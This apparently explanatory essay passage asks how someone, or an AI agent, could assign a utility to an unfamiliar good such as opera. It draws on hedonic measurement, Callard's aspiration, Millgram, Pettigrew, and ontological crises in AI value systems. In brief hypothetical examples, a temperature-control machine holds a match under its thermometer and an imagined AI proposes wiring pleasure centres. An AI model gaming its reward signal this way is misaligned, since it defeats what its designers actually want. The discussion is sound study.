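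Doctors can also change the signal directly. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a 60-year-old patient whose accumbens doctors stimulated with electrodes. The patient suddenly developed a strong preference for Johnny Cash's music and didn't tire of it. This is only one case, but it suggests that the accumbens helps produce musical preferences rather than merely reflecting them. A surgeon might therefore raise the reading for opera without changing the opera. Mara could reasonably refuse the operation, just as most people would refuse a pill that made them love counting ceiling tiles.

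### The number of good lives

XiXiDu's more generous unit was the number of conscious beings whose lives are worth living. If Mara's life is already worth living, it counts as one such life whether she stays in, reads, dances or goes to the opera, so by this measure all four evenings are, strangely, equally good. The opera ticket matters only if it changes whether a life is worth living, or if she could have saved someone with the money.

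This unit also depends on the kind of value it is supposed to provide. To judge whether a life is worth living, we need to know how much the things in it are worth, and for some people those things include opera. The count also ignores how good each life is, so a billion lives that are barely worth living count for more than 999 million wonderful ones.

We could avoid the last problem by adding up everyone's pleasure instead of counting lives. *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (2025) describes how Edgeworth tried to do this, using a function for each individual that accounted for their capacity for pleasure. But then the unit is pleasure again, and we also have to measure each person's capacity for it.

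### Learning and surprise

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a quantity called compression progress, which we can define without mentioning pleasure. An observer makes compression progress by learning to describe something more briefly, and in his theory, the thing is interesting to the observer to the extent that this is happening. Say Mara needs 1,000 bits to store the tunes in the first act of an opera. Then she notices that the villain's theme is the hero's theme played backwards, and now she needs only 700. Her progress is 300 bits, and the faster she makes it, the more interesting the opera is to her.

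As Gershman explains in *Subjective functions* (2025), rewarding an agent for improving its predictions, instead of for prediction error, keeps it from getting stuck on noise. An agent that looked for whatever it predicts worst would sit in front of radio static forever. Static earns no reward for improvement because it has no pattern to find. If the agent needs 1,000 bits to describe it at the start, it still needs 1,000 after an hour. A ticking metronome also earns nothing, because the agent could describe it in a few bits from the beginning.

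Some evidence suggests that prediction is part of what people enjoy in music. *The musical brain, volume II*, an editorial, reports a study in which people tended to like music when it confirmed an uncertain prediction or violated a confident one. *Surprise-related activation in the nucleus accumbens interacts with music-induced pleasantness* found that musical surprises produced a stronger response in the nucleus accumbens among listeners who found the music more pleasant.

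But compression progress leaves out a lot of what people value in art. Someone who knows an opera by heart has no patterns left to find, but may still want to hear it every year. The measure can also be high for things nobody wants to hear, such as XiXiDu's tune made from the digits of π. A million of these digits look random, so storing them takes about 3.3 million bits. If someone then tells Mara that they are the digits of π, she needs only a short program that calculates them, which is more progress than any opera could give her so quickly.

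Gershman's own proposal uses a different quantity, and he offers it as an account of how people or machines might choose their goals. The agent picks a situation as its goal and gets a reward of 1 when it reaches it. The value of the goal, *V*, is the reward the agent can expect, with a discount for delay. The agent also has its own estimate of this value, which may be wrong. It looks for goals with a high expected prediction error:

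expected prediction error = *V* − the agent's estimate of *V*

Suppose a reward loses a tenth of its value with each week of delay. Mara could learn to sing an opera chorus in ten weeks but thinks it would take twenty. The goal's value is 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35, and her estimate is 0.9²⁰, or 0.12, so the expected prediction error is 0.23. A dance step that she knows she can learn in a week has a value of 0.9, but she already expects this, so its prediction error is 0. She also knows that singing the lead role on Friday is impossible, so that error is also 0. She should choose the chorus because it has the largest expected error. Once she finds out how quickly she learns such things, the error falls to zero and she moves on to another goal.

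This quantity partly avoids XiXiDu's problem with wireheading. If a device made everything blissful, Mara would soon expect the bliss, and the prediction error would disappear. Gershman also considers a mixture of value and prediction error, so that the agent can still prefer the better of two goals it knows well.

However, an agent that knew it was underestimating a goal by 0.23 could correct its estimate. Gershman's calculation assumes that the estimate stays fixed or changes slowly. Because every goal earns the same reward of 1, their values differ only because the agent can reach some sooner or more reliably than others. In this example, 0.23 measures how pleasantly surprised Mara will be by her progress, not how much singing a chorus matters to her.

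The agent also can't choose a situation as a goal until it can represent that situation. The hunter-gatherer couldn't pick "understanding a proof in category theory" before he had the concept. Gershman acknowledges that he hasn't yet turned the framework into a practical algorithm, and that experiments are still needed to measure how well it predicts people's choices.

### When the readings conflict with old values

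Of these quantities, pleasure is the most plausible candidate for something Mara wants. But even her pleasure readings aren't proportional to her old utilities. Home, the novel and dancing measure 0, 3 and 4, while she values them at 0, 6 and 10. A unit of pleasure is therefore worth 2 if we calibrate on the novel and 2.5 if we calibrate on dancing.

| Evening | Pleasure | Old utility | Utility at 2 per unit | Utility at 2.5 per unit |
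|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Novel | 3 | 6 | 6 | 7.5 |
| Dancing | 4 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Opera | 5 | none | 10 | 12.5 |

No choice of unit fits all three old values. Moving the zero doesn't help, because the first 3 units of pleasure add 6 to her utility and the fourth adds another 4.

If Mara keeps her old values and uses the readings only for opera, her choice on Friday depends on how she calibrates them. If she calibrates them on dancing, opera is worth 12.5 and she should go. If she calibrates them on the novel, opera is worth 10, the same as dancing, even though she enjoyed opera more. The readings give no reason to prefer either calibration.

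If she gives up the old values instead, the calibration stops mattering, because the last two columns represent the same preferences on different scales. In both columns, a novel is as good as a 0.75 chance of dancing, and dancing is as good as a 0.8 chance of opera, where the alternative in each gamble is staying home. But she used to think that a novel was only as good as a 0.6 chance of dancing, and now she has to treat that as a mistake.

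Mara could try to keep both by using a curve instead of a fixed rate. If *q* is the amount of pleasure, the formula *q*(*q* + 1)/2 turns 0, 3 and 4 into 0, 6 and 10, and gives opera 15. This may be legitimate, because someone can care only about pleasure and still enjoy gambling with it. But many other curves pass through the same three points. One that continues at the rate between the novel and dancing gives opera 14, and one that flattens out after dancing might give it 10.1. As long as she always prefers more pleasure, opera must be worth more than 10. That settles Friday's choice, but opera could still have any of infinitely many values.

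Sometimes the measured reading should override a person's own rating. Kahneman and colleagues report that when people compare descriptions of a short and a long painful episode like those in the cold-water experiment, almost all choose the short one. They can see that the extra pain makes the long one worse. If Mara's 10 for dancing came from one wonderful song at the end of the night, she might look at the record of her pleasure and agree that she had overrated the evening.

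But she might also look at the record and say that she goes dancing to be with her oldest friends, and would go even if the evenings were less fun. In that case, the instrument has measured her pleasure accurately, but pleasure was only part of what she wanted, so she has no mistake to correct.

### Whether a unit leaves only one value

XiXiDu feared that measuring utility in a unit would reduce many values to one. Whether it does depends on the unit. Bentham suggested measuring a pleasure by the sum of money that the person would enjoy just as much. If a dollar is worth half a unit of utility to Mara, a novel is worth $12 to her and dancing $20. We can express both in dollars without concluding that she wants only dollars. But this kind of unit can't help her assign a utility to opera, because she would first have to know how much she would pay for it.

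A unit can help Mara assign utility to opera only if we can measure it without consulting her preferences. If utility is just the amount of that unit, two evenings with the same amount must be equally good, however else they differ. So a unit that solved Mara's problem would also reduce her values to one.

Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), tests whether people accept this reduction. The machine could give you any experiences you liked, such as those of writing a great novel, while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. You wouldn't know they weren't real. Nozick thought most of us would refuse to plug in for life, because we want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, not just feel as if we were.

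A hedonist could reply that people refuse because they distrust the machine or don't want to abandon their families. They may also prefer the life they are used to. We can check for that preference by imagining that we have always been in the machine and asking whether we would want to leave. Someone who would stay may be attached to the familiar rather than to reality.

Mara can try a version with lower stakes, in which a headset perfectly reproduces one evening at the opera and her pleasure would be 5 either way. If she would pay even a dollar extra to hear real singers, she values something besides pleasure. Her preference differs from the mistake in the cold-water experiment because she already knows that the readings are the same and still prefers the theatre, though a hedonist can still call it a mistake.

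Philosophers of art have had a similar argument about drugs. Some believe that the artistic merit of a work depends on the value of experiencing it. Critics object that if a drug could produce the same experience as a painting, this view would absurdly give the drug the same merit. Grant (2022) replies in *A sensible experientialism?* that only the thing someone experiences can have merit in this way, and in a drug-induced hallucination that thing is the hallucinated painting, not the drug. This is a good reply about merit, but it doesn't settle whether Mara should buy a ticket or the drug.

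Grant also discusses Picasso's *Guernica*, which people find shocking and disorienting. An instrument that measured a viewer's pleasure might give a negative reading. Grant argues that experiencing the painting with understanding is good because the painting is good in itself. If this is right, we have to know something about the value of the work before we can tell how valuable the experience is, so Mara can't start from a reading of the experience.

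John Stuart Mill tried to keep pleasure as the only thing worth wanting for its own sake while allowing some pleasures to be better in quality than others. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he proposed comparing two pleasures by asking people who know both well. If nearly all of them would choose one over any amount of the other, even though the one they choose brings more discontent, Mill considered it the higher pleasure.

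This need not violate continuity. Suppose *n* evenings of dancing are worth 20*n*/(*n* + 1) to Mara. One evening is worth 10, nine are worth 18, and no number of evenings reaches 20. If opera is worth 25, she would choose one opera over any amount of dancing, and every utility is still an ordinary number. Mill has to give up the idea that pleasure adds up, because if it did, enough dancing would contain more pleasure than any opera.

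Mill's judges can't just be reporting a measured quantity, because they may prefer the experience that has less of it. Their testimony is useful to Mara, like the reports she might collect from opera-goers. It is less useful to the hunter-gatherer, because most people who know category theory well liked it enough to continue, and he would hear little from those who gave up after a month.

*Complexity of Value* argues more generally that no simple quantity can capture what people want. It begins with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people seem to value for their own sake, including knowledge, friendship, freedom, beauty, and adventure and novelty. It then describes an imaginary programmer explaining "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI first suggests filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After more explanation it suggests a brain with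 a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person in a simulated world. Each time, the programmer has to add something that didn't follow from the earlier answers. The AI is in much the same position as someone trying to work out the value of opera from the values of home, novels and dancing.

The argument also relies on counting. There are 2⁸⁰ times as many strings of 1,000 bytes as strings of 990 bytes, so hardly any 1,000-byte string has a description even 10 bytes shorter. If our values are like a long string, we shouldn't expect a short formula for them. But the counting argument applies to strings chosen at random, and our values come from evolution, upbringing and culture, which could have left patterns in them. Patterns can make a short description possible, as when a few laws of motion replace huge tables of planetary positions. The counting argument is a reason to be suspicious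 of any proposed formula, but the headset is better evidence against pleasure in particular.

*Fake Utility Functions* offers a test for anyone who claims to have found the one true value. Its example is a person who says that only complexity matters, and defends this by pointing out that a love of complexity would lead mothers to love their children. Someone who really valued only complexity would instead say that a mother's love matters only because it is complex. Mara can ask whether the singing matters to her only because it gives her pleasure, so that she would happily replace it with anything that gave her slightly more. If not, she can't learn everything she needs to know about opera's value by measuring her pleasure.

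### Numbers without a physical unit

XiXiDu also worried that a utility with no physical unit must be inconsistent. Mara's numbers do have a unit, which is a tenth of the difference between an evening at home and an evening of dancing. The Celsius scale began in a similar way, with a degree defined as a hundredth of the difference between the freezing and boiling points of water. Mara's unit doesn't have to correspond to a physical quantity. Probabilities have no physical unit either, and that doesn't make them inconsistent.

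A physical unit does not guarantee consistency either. Suppose Mara measures her pleasure perfectly, keeps her old value of 10 for dancing, and works out opera's value from her pleasure readings, but calibrates them on dancing one week and on the novel the next. In the first week opera is worth 12.5, so she pays $4, or 2 units of utility, to exchange her dance ticket for an opera ticket. In the second week opera is worth 10, the same as dancing, so she accepts a penny to swap back. She then has her dance ticket again and $3.99 less than she started with.

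## Learning to value something by practising it

So far, Mara has tried to settle opera's value at a single moment, by imagining an evening, choosing a number or taking a reading. People who love opera often came to value it over years of listening, and couldn't name a day on which they gave it a value. Mara could do the same by taking a course, going every week and seeing what she thinks of opera in two years. But she doesn't value opera yet, so she needs some other reason to sit through one this Friday.

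### A student of classical music

*The Problem of Self-Creation*, a chapter of Callard's book *Aspiration* (2018), describes someone who wants to appreciate classical music but doesn't yet. She arranges to meet a friend at the symphony so that she can't back out and see a film instead. She tries to win her music teacher's approval, and she pinches herself during the concert to stay awake. A music lover wouldn't need to do any of this. Callard calls such a person an aspirant, someone who works to acquire a value she only partly grasps.

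People can also change themselves to serve values they already have, which Callard (2017) calls self-cultivation in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*. As a vegetarian visiting relatives in Hungary, she kept refusing the meat they had cooked. She already valued hospitality and decided that a good guest would eat the meat and enjoy it, so she tried to change her tastes. When she began a doctorate in classics, by contrast, the only goal she could have named was "a fulfilling life". She tried to find out what was good about Greek and Latin by translating thousands of pages of them.

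Callard's theory answers a dilemma that she adapts from the philosopher Galen Strawson and that resembles XiXiDu's. Suppose Mara comes to value opera. If this new value follows from her old ones, she has only worked out what she already wanted. If it doesn't, the change seems to be something that happened to her, like a blow to the head, rather than something she did for a reason.

Callard replies that the later self sets the standard for the earlier one, not the reverse, as the dilemma assumes. The student judges her listening by how a music lover would listen, although she can only half imagine this, and she hopes that the person she becomes will approve of what she is doing now. This doesn't require the future to affect the past, because the student's present, half-formed ideas cause her actions, and her later self only provides the standard for judging them.

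No single decision makes someone an aspirant. In *Aspiration*, a review of the book, Thomason explains that people who become parents have usually spent a long time imagining parenthood and watching other people's children, so deciding to have a child is only one step in a longer change. But Mara still has to choose what to do each Friday, so she needs a reason each time.

### The reason that moves the student

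Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, illustrates Callard's account of this reason with two students in a music class, Brad and Jane. Brad wants a good grade and would be happy to get one without learning to appreciate music. Jane wants a good grade too, and may promise herself chocolate if she listens a little longer. But she would refuse any way of getting the grade that didn't also help her appreciate music.

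Callard says Jane acts on a "proleptic" reason, which has two faces. One appeals to the person she is now, who cares about grades and chocolate, and the other reflects the person she is trying to become, who cares about music. If Jane said she was listening for the music, she would be overstating her love of it, and if she mentioned only the grade, she would be giving Brad's reason. The grade stands in for a reason she can't fully appreciate yet.

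Callard considers several simpler explanations, which thiagovscoelho (2023) sets out in *Aspiration summary*, a blogger's guide to the book. Jane is trying to hear what music lovers hear, so she isn't just pretending to love music, which would only require convincing other people. Nor is she just relying on her teacher's word that music is worthwhile, because she expects to need that word less and less, whereas a patient can rely on a doctor without ever learning medicine.

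A more serious objection is that Jane already wants to become a music lover. The class is a means of satisfying that desire, so we don't need a special kind of reason to explain why she goes.

Callard answers by asking what the desire is based on. If Jane wants to love music only to seem cultured, the desire can't explain years of work, since she could stop once she seemed cultured enough. If she wants to love music for its own sake, the desire depends on a value she doesn't yet grasp, so it has the same two faces as before. Callard adds, in a passage Katsafanas quotes, that a desire for music can explain why someone tries to satisfy that desire, but not why she tries to strengthen it.

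Katsafanas is unconvinced, partly because of his own experience. He used to hate running, but he liked being outside, clearing his mind and facing a challenge. He made himself run, it became easier, he noticed more to enjoy about it, and eventually he loved running itself. He had ordinary reasons to run at every stage, and they changed over time. He also doubts that a reason is special because it has two inseparable parts. An athlete who looks for opponents who are hard but not impossible to beat wants both a challenge and a win, and nobody finds this mysterious.

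Callard had already considered a critic who says that a learner's weak early interest explains everything that follows. She answers that this makes students look like informed shoppers who know what they want before they enter the store, when students go to college partly to find out what to want. She describes students well, but this doesn't refute Katsafanas. He accepts that learners have only a vague idea of their goal, and thinks that a vague idea is enough to act on, as it is in much of life.

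Katsafanas seems right that Mara doesn't need a special kind of reason to enrol in a course. But an ordinary desire to become an opera lover wouldn't give her a utility for opera either. To weigh that desire against a novel, she has to know how good it would be to love opera, which depends largely on how good opera is. This was easier for Katsafanas as a runner, because he could judge from the start how much he valued fresh air and a clear head.

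### Pleasure and boredom as evidence

If Mara can't work out the value of opera beforehand, she may be able to learn it as she goes. The philosopher Elijah Millgram defended this idea in *Practical Induction* (1997). In ordinary induction, someone whose tram has been late ten times concludes that it will probably be late again. Millgram thinks people can reason similarly about what to want. If Mara enjoys the singing on four Fridays and judges each evening worth having, she can conclude that opera is worth going to, or that it isn't if she is bored on all four. Millgram's *Summary* (2011), written about a later book, restates the claim that people have to learn what matters from experience and that this learning really is inference.

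In this theory, pleasure is a guide to what matters, not the goal itself. Similarly, a driver watches the fuel gauge because she wants petrol in the tank. If someone took a pill to enjoy counting ceiling tiles, their pleasure would mislead them, like a gauge jammed at "full".

Millgram mainly argues that agents with fixed ends do badly in new surroundings. Suppose XiXiDu's hunter-gatherer moves to a modern city, still wanting only to kill large animals and become chief of his clan. The city has no large animals and no clan, so being good at finding ways to achieve his ends doesn't help him. But he may notice that he enjoys repairing engines and that shooting galleries bore him. If he can treat these experiences as evidence of what is worth doing, he can acquire ends that suit the city. Millgram argues that people couldn't run their lives without learning new ends in this way, since their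 circumstances keep changing.

Millgram later had second thoughts about this style of argument. In the *Summary*, he asks whether we can establish a claim about logic, namely that practical induction is a valid form of inference, by showing that we couldn't do without it. There is reason to doubt that this works, since needing a reliable compass in fog doesn't make the one in your pocket reliable.

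Instrumentalists, who hold that reasoning can only find means to ends we already have, would also describe the hunter-gatherer differently. They'd say that he wanted enjoyment all along and has learned, by ordinary induction, that engines provide it. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, which is about how an artificial intelligence might learn human values, gives a general argument for this view:

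1. An arbitrary change, such as one caused by a cosmic ray hitting the brain, isn't learning.
2. Learning therefore requires feedback about error, and an error is a departure from some standard.
3. If an agent revises a goal because it falls short of a standard, meeting that standard was the agent's real final goal, and the revised goal was only a means.

The chess program AlphaZero, for example, learned to value its queen, but it will happily sacrifice the queen to win a game.

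A defender of Millgram can deny that there must be a single fixed standard. Mara might judge opera partly by whether she enjoys it, and judge her enjoyments partly by what else she cares about, as someone does when she decides she would be better off without the pleasure of gloating. Petersen himself thinks a complex final value might be learnable if it is the right blend of many simpler ones. If so, Mara could learn what opera is worth, but its value would depend on simpler things she already valued, so opera would be less new than it seemed.

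Pleasure is also hard to use as evidence in practice, because people's goals affect what they enjoy. In *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, a review of psychological research, Molinaro and Collins (2023) note that how satisfied runners are after a marathon depends on the time they were aiming for. Once Mara sets herself the goal of appreciating opera, she may leave the theatre happy because she stayed awake through the third act. That pleasure is evidence that she is making progress towards her goal, but not that the goal is worth reaching.

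People may also adjust their wants to fit what they can get, like the fox who can't reach the grapes and concludes they are sour. Petersen calls this "thinkful wishing", the reverse of wishful thinking. If the dance hall closes and Mara soon decides she never cared much for dancing, she may have learned something about dancing, or she may only have made the loss easier to bear. She could find out by seeing whether she still feels this way when the hall reopens.

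### What repeated exposure does to taste

If practice can make people like anything, Mara can learn little about opera from the fact that she likes it after two years of practice. Psychologists have found that people often come to like things simply because they have seen them before, which is called the mere-exposure effect. In *Gustave Caillebotte, French Impressionism, and mere exposure* (2003), James Cutting tested whether this applies to art. His students tended to prefer the Impressionist paintings that appeared more often in books, which they had probably seen more often. Those paintings might also have been better, so Cutting repeatedly showed the lesser-known ones to a class, for a few seconds at a time, over a course of lectures. Afterwards, the class no longer preferred the famous paintings.

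This suggests that paintings can stay famous partly because they are already famous. But the lesser-known paintings in Cutting's study were also serious Impressionist works, and his students may have needed several looks to notice how good they were. If so, exposure made the paintings more familiar and also helped the students appreciate them.

Aaron Meskin and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in *Mere Exposure to Bad Art* (2013). They showed students paintings by Thomas Kinkade, a popular American painter of glowing cottages whom critics generally despise, and by the Victorian painter John Everett Millais. The more often students had seen a Kinkade, the less they liked it, but repeated viewing didn't make them like the Millais paintings less.

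Repeated viewing did not make the students like the Kinkades more, so its effect must depend on the pictures or on what viewers bring to them. The result could mean that people see more of a painting each time, including its faults. It could also mean that people tire quickly of sugary pictures, whatever their merit, or that the students had absorbed the critics' contempt for this kind of painting. The study compared only two painters, and looking at a painting for a few seconds is hardly practice. Stigler and Becker explain a growing love of music as growing skill, not a change of taste. They could explain this result too, by supposing that looking builds the skill to enjoy Millais and uses up the capacity to enjoy Kinkade.

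Even if the critics are right about Kinkade, the experiment doesn't show that the students' final opinions already existed and only had to be discovered. The direction of a change can be fixed in advance even when its size isn't. Mara, for example, might be bound to like opera more with practice, while how much more depends on how she practises.

We could test whether training reveals the value of opera to a beginner or helps to create it by giving two similar groups of beginners different training. One group might start with short comedies and the other with long tragedies. If both groups valued opera at about 12 after two years, that would suggest that training reveals a value. If one group valued it at 20 and the other at 4, the training would have helped to create the value. Neither Cutting nor Meskin and colleagues ran a comparison like this.

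### Averaging the earlier and later selves

Suppose the training would work on Mara. She now values going to the opera at −2, and in two years she would value it at 20. Her other values would stay the same, at 0 for staying at home, 6 for reading a novel and 10 for dancing. The dance hall is closed for repairs, so she is now deciding whether to spend her Fridays on opera or on novels. She currently prefers novels but would prefer opera after the training.

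Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued in 2006 that there is no rational way to make a choice like this. According to Callard, she thought the choice "straddles two discontinuous personalities with two different rationality bases", and that siding with either personality would be arbitrary.

Richard Pettigrew proposes a compromise in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He treats a person's selves at different times rather like members of a group who disagree, and takes a weighted average of their utilities. If *w* is the weight of Mara's later self, and 1 − *w* is the weight of her earlier self, then:

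value of opera = 20*w* − 2(1 − *w*) = 22*w* − 2

The novel is worth 6 to both selves, so its average is 6 whatever the weights are. Opera is better when 22*w* − 2 is greater than 6, or when *w* is above about 0.36.

This calculation assumes that a unit of utility means the same for both selves. But the zero and unit of each self's scale are arbitrary, so we could just as well rescale each one so that the self's worst evening is 0 and its best is 1.

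| Evening | Earlier self | Later self | Earlier self, from 0 to 1 | Later self, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opera | −2 | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| Home | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Novel | 6 | 6 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Dancing | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.50 |

Opera is now worth *w* and the novel is worth 0.67(1 − *w*) + 0.30*w*, so opera is better only when *w* is above 0.49. If Mara gives her later self a weight of 0.4, she should choose opera on the original scales and the novel on the new ones, even though both sets of numbers represent the same preferences.

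The original scales are right if the difference between staying at home and going dancing matters as much to the later Mara as to the earlier one. This is plausible if the training has changed only her attitude to opera. But her choices can't confirm it, because she would make the same choices between lotteries if everything had come to matter twice as much to her. In that case, her later utilities should be doubled, to 40 for opera and 12 for a novel, and opera would be the better choice for any *w* above 0.22. To rule this out, she needs other evidence, such as memories of how much she used to look forward to dancing or records of her pleasure that she can compare.

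Scales from 0 to 1 prevent either self from outvoting the other just by having larger numbers. But they imply that learning to love opera has made dancing matter less. The difference between home and dancing falls from 0.83 to 0.50, although Mara may enjoy dancing as much as ever. These scales also depend on which outcomes are on the list. If we add a Friday at the dentist, which both selves value at −30, the earlier self's scale runs from −30 to 10 and the later self's from −30 to 20. The weight at which opera wins then falls from 0.49 to 0.42, even though going to the dentist is not one of the options being considered.

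Mara therefore has better grounds for the original scales, provided she has some reason to think her old evenings still matter to her as much as they did. The hunter-gatherer may not have this reason. After ten years of category theory, he might not care about anything in the same way as before, and so would have nothing he could use to match the two scales.

She also has to choose the weight. If she weights each self by how long it lasts, two years of training followed by twenty years of loving opera would give the later self a weight of 20/22, or 0.91, so opera would win on either pair of scales. But weighting by duration would justify almost any lasting change. She might instead give more weight to selves who resemble her present one, which would favour novels. And if she sticks to novels, her opera-loving self will never exist, so it's unclear why that self's rating of the novels should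 count. If only the earlier self's rating of them counts, opera still wins on the original scales when *w* is above 0.36, because both selves gave the novels a 6. On the scales from 0 to 1, *w* would have to be above 0.67.

### Values that approve of themselves

A more basic problem with averaging is that it can also recommend a pill that makes Mara value counting ceiling tiles. If the pill raised her utility for an evening of counting from −2 to 20, she should take it whenever her later self's weight is above 0.36, just as with opera. She would then be as glad of her new value as she would have been of a love of opera.

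We should expect this gladness if we accept the account of valuing that Callard adopts from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler. On this account, valuing something means believing it's good, being emotionally sensitive to it, seeing it as a source of reasons, and thinking all these responses are warranted. A person can want something without approving of the want, like an addict who wishes he didn't crave a drug. But if approval is part of valuing, anyone who has acquired a value will approve of it, however she acquired it.

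Mara can't solve this problem by asking whether the value is a good one because, as Callard points out, someone who asks this while holding the value has her "finger on the scales". If the later Mara asks instead whether someone who cared only about novels and dancing ought to care about opera, she gets an answer about a different person. Callard makes this point to show that people can't create values simply by endorsing them, but it also implies that Mara will find it hard to check a value once she has it.

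The problem is awkward for Callard because she makes the later self the standard. In her 2017 essay, she assumes that all the changes she discusses are for the better. This is reasonable in an essay about how progress is possible, but Mara can't assume it when deciding whether to enrol.

Mara can ask whether the process would have led her to approve of anything at all. Suppose half of all art forms are worth loving, and a course of training leads 80 percent of students to love an art form that is worth loving but only 20 percent to love one that isn't. If Mara takes the course and ends up loving opera, the probability that opera is worth loving rises from 0.5 to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1), or 0.8. If she had instead taken a pill that makes everyone love everything, the probability would have stayed at 0.5. The students who came to like Kinkade's work less are mildly encouraging, because they suggest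 that repeated exposure doesn't make people love whatever art they see.

This reasoning assumes that whether opera is worth loving doesn't depend on whether Mara has come to love it. If her training creates the value, the course has no error rate, and her approval afterwards is evidence only of what she now wants. She can still ask what she has lost by changing. After two years of opera, she enjoys novels and dancing as much as before and remembers why she once preferred a novel. Someone who is content after a lobotomy, by contrast, may no longer be able to understand what he used to care about, so it isn't reassuring that he doesn't miss it.

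## Carrying a utility function over to a new model of the world

Mara added opera to her list and kept her old evenings on it. An agent can also replace its whole description of the world, and the new description may share nothing with the old one. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of a machine that has to keep part of a room at a certain temperature. The machine has learned classical physics, so its utility function depends on the movement of atoms. It then switches to quantum physics, and its new model may not mention atoms at all. The machine may then have no utility for any state it can now describe, whereas Mara is missing only the one for opera. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is an agent's model of what exists.

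Designers could avoid the crisis by defining utility over sensor readings, since the possible readings stay the same whatever the agent believes about physics. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about the room, not the readings. A machine whose only goal is a thermometer reading of 20 degrees could hold a match under the thermometer instead of heating the room.

### De Blanc's translation

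De Blanc instead translates the old utility function into the new model. Both models have a finite number of hidden states. When the agent acts, the model moves to another state with some probability, and each state produces sensor readings with certain probabilities. The translation has four steps:

1. Map each new state to a probability distribution over old states, and map each old state back to the new ones in the same way.
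2. Test the maps by simulation. Start in a new state, translate it into the old model, take an action there and translate the result back. This should match the new model's own prediction. Do the same in the other direction, and check that the models also agree about sensor readings.
3. Measure the mismatches with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as one becomes a worse approximation of the other. Choose the maps with the smallest total.
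4. Give each new state the average utility of the old states it maps to, weighted by their probabilities.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that there are five squares. In the best of ten computer searches, each end of the new corridor mapped to the same end of the old one, and the middle square mapped about equally to the old second and third squares. As most people would expect, the right end kept its utility of 1 and every other square got 0.

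The match between the models is rougher than this suggests. Suppose the agent uses the old model to simulate a step to the right from the new second square. That square maps to the old second square, and the step leads to the old third. Mapping back gives the new third square, where the agent would really end up, a probability of only 28 percent, and gives the new fourth square 72 percent. The error is harmless if the agent only wants to reach the right end. But if it had wanted to stand on the old third square, the new fourth square would have a utility of 1 and the new middle square about a half.

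De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and too slow for large models. The method also bases the maps on how states behave, not on what the agent valued about them.

### Why a translated value can't exceed the old best

Suppose Mara's translation maps opera half to the novel and half to dancing. Opera is then worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 10 = 8. Unlike under the rule that gives every unfamiliar thing a 0, her preferences don't depend on the scale she uses. If home, the novel and dancing are instead worth 5, 17 and 25, opera is worth 21 and her preferences are the same.

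But an average of 0, 6 and 10 must lie between 0 and 10, so the translation can't rate opera above dancing or below staying in, whatever opera is like. A designer may want this limit, since a heating system that learns quantum physics shouldn't then assign something else a higher utility than a warm room. A person, though, might come to love opera more than anything she has known, and the translation rules that out before she has heard any.

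A looser kind of translation can exceed the old best. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines linear translations between ontologies, which multiply and add features without requiring the multipliers to be probabilities. In the earlier table of characteristics, opera had two thirds as much story as a novel and four fifths as much music as dancing. If Mara adds these fractions of their utilities, opera gets 2/3 × 6 + 4/5 × 10 = 12. (To get the same preferences on every scale, she also has to give home a weight of −7/15, so that the weights add up to 1.)

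The 12 still includes only old values, so it leaves out the trained voice, whether Mara would love or hate it. Translation can therefore preserve what she already values but can't account for a new value.

### Revising only part of the model

Often only part of a model changes. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (Vassend, 2026) proposes a way to tell which utilities to reconsider when an agent discovers a new effect. The paper treats total value as a sum of terms, one for each variable in a causal model. Each term is the value that the variable adds once its direct effects are given.

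Suppose a patient values orange juice at 2 and a medicine at 5, and thinks they have no effects in common, so having both is worth 7. She then learns that together they cause a nasty side effect. She has to assign a value to the side effect, say −10, and reconsider her values for the juice and the medicine, because they cause it directly. If those values stay at 2 and 5, having both is now worth −3. She can keep every other value in her model, however large the model is.

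An agent can use this to see where to look, if its model includes all the shared effects of its variables. But the patient has to supply the −10. If Mara added opera to such a model as something she might value beyond its effects, the value of the new term would be the same number she was missing before.

### Extending a concept that comes apart

AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong works on concept extrapolation, which he describes in the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* as extending a concept to situations where the features that used to define it no longer go together. In one of his examples, an AI gets its rewards from pictures of smiling people with "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with "sad" written on them. Later it can produce an unsmiling face with "happy" written on it. The original rewards don't show whether the smile or the word mattered,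 so the AI should generate several candidate interpretations of the reward instead of settling on one.

Almost any concept has a huge number of possible extensions. For example, a picture of one zero above another has hundreds of features, since every curve of each digit is a feature. Armstrong suggests that new cases show which distinctions matter. Once the AI sees a zero above a one, it has to determine whether the label "zero" referred to the top or bottom digit.

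Mara's dance nights always combined music with the company of friends. If she went to the opera alone, she would have the music without the friends. One way of extending what she liked about dancing might give opera a 9 and another a 1, and both would fit all her old choices.

Armstrong thinks that some concepts have only one sensible extension. For example, a car in a new colour is still a car. Temperature has at least two successors, the quantity physicists define and the feeling of being hot or cold, while the ancient Greek elements of air and fire have no real successor in physics. A single extension is easiest to find when the old concept was an approximation to something simpler, as often happens in physics. He doesn't believe that human values are pieces of one well-defined utility function, so he doesn't expect every one of them to have a single sensible extension. He says, for example,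 that the value of the *Mona Lisa* in human lives is undefined for people who haven't worked it out.

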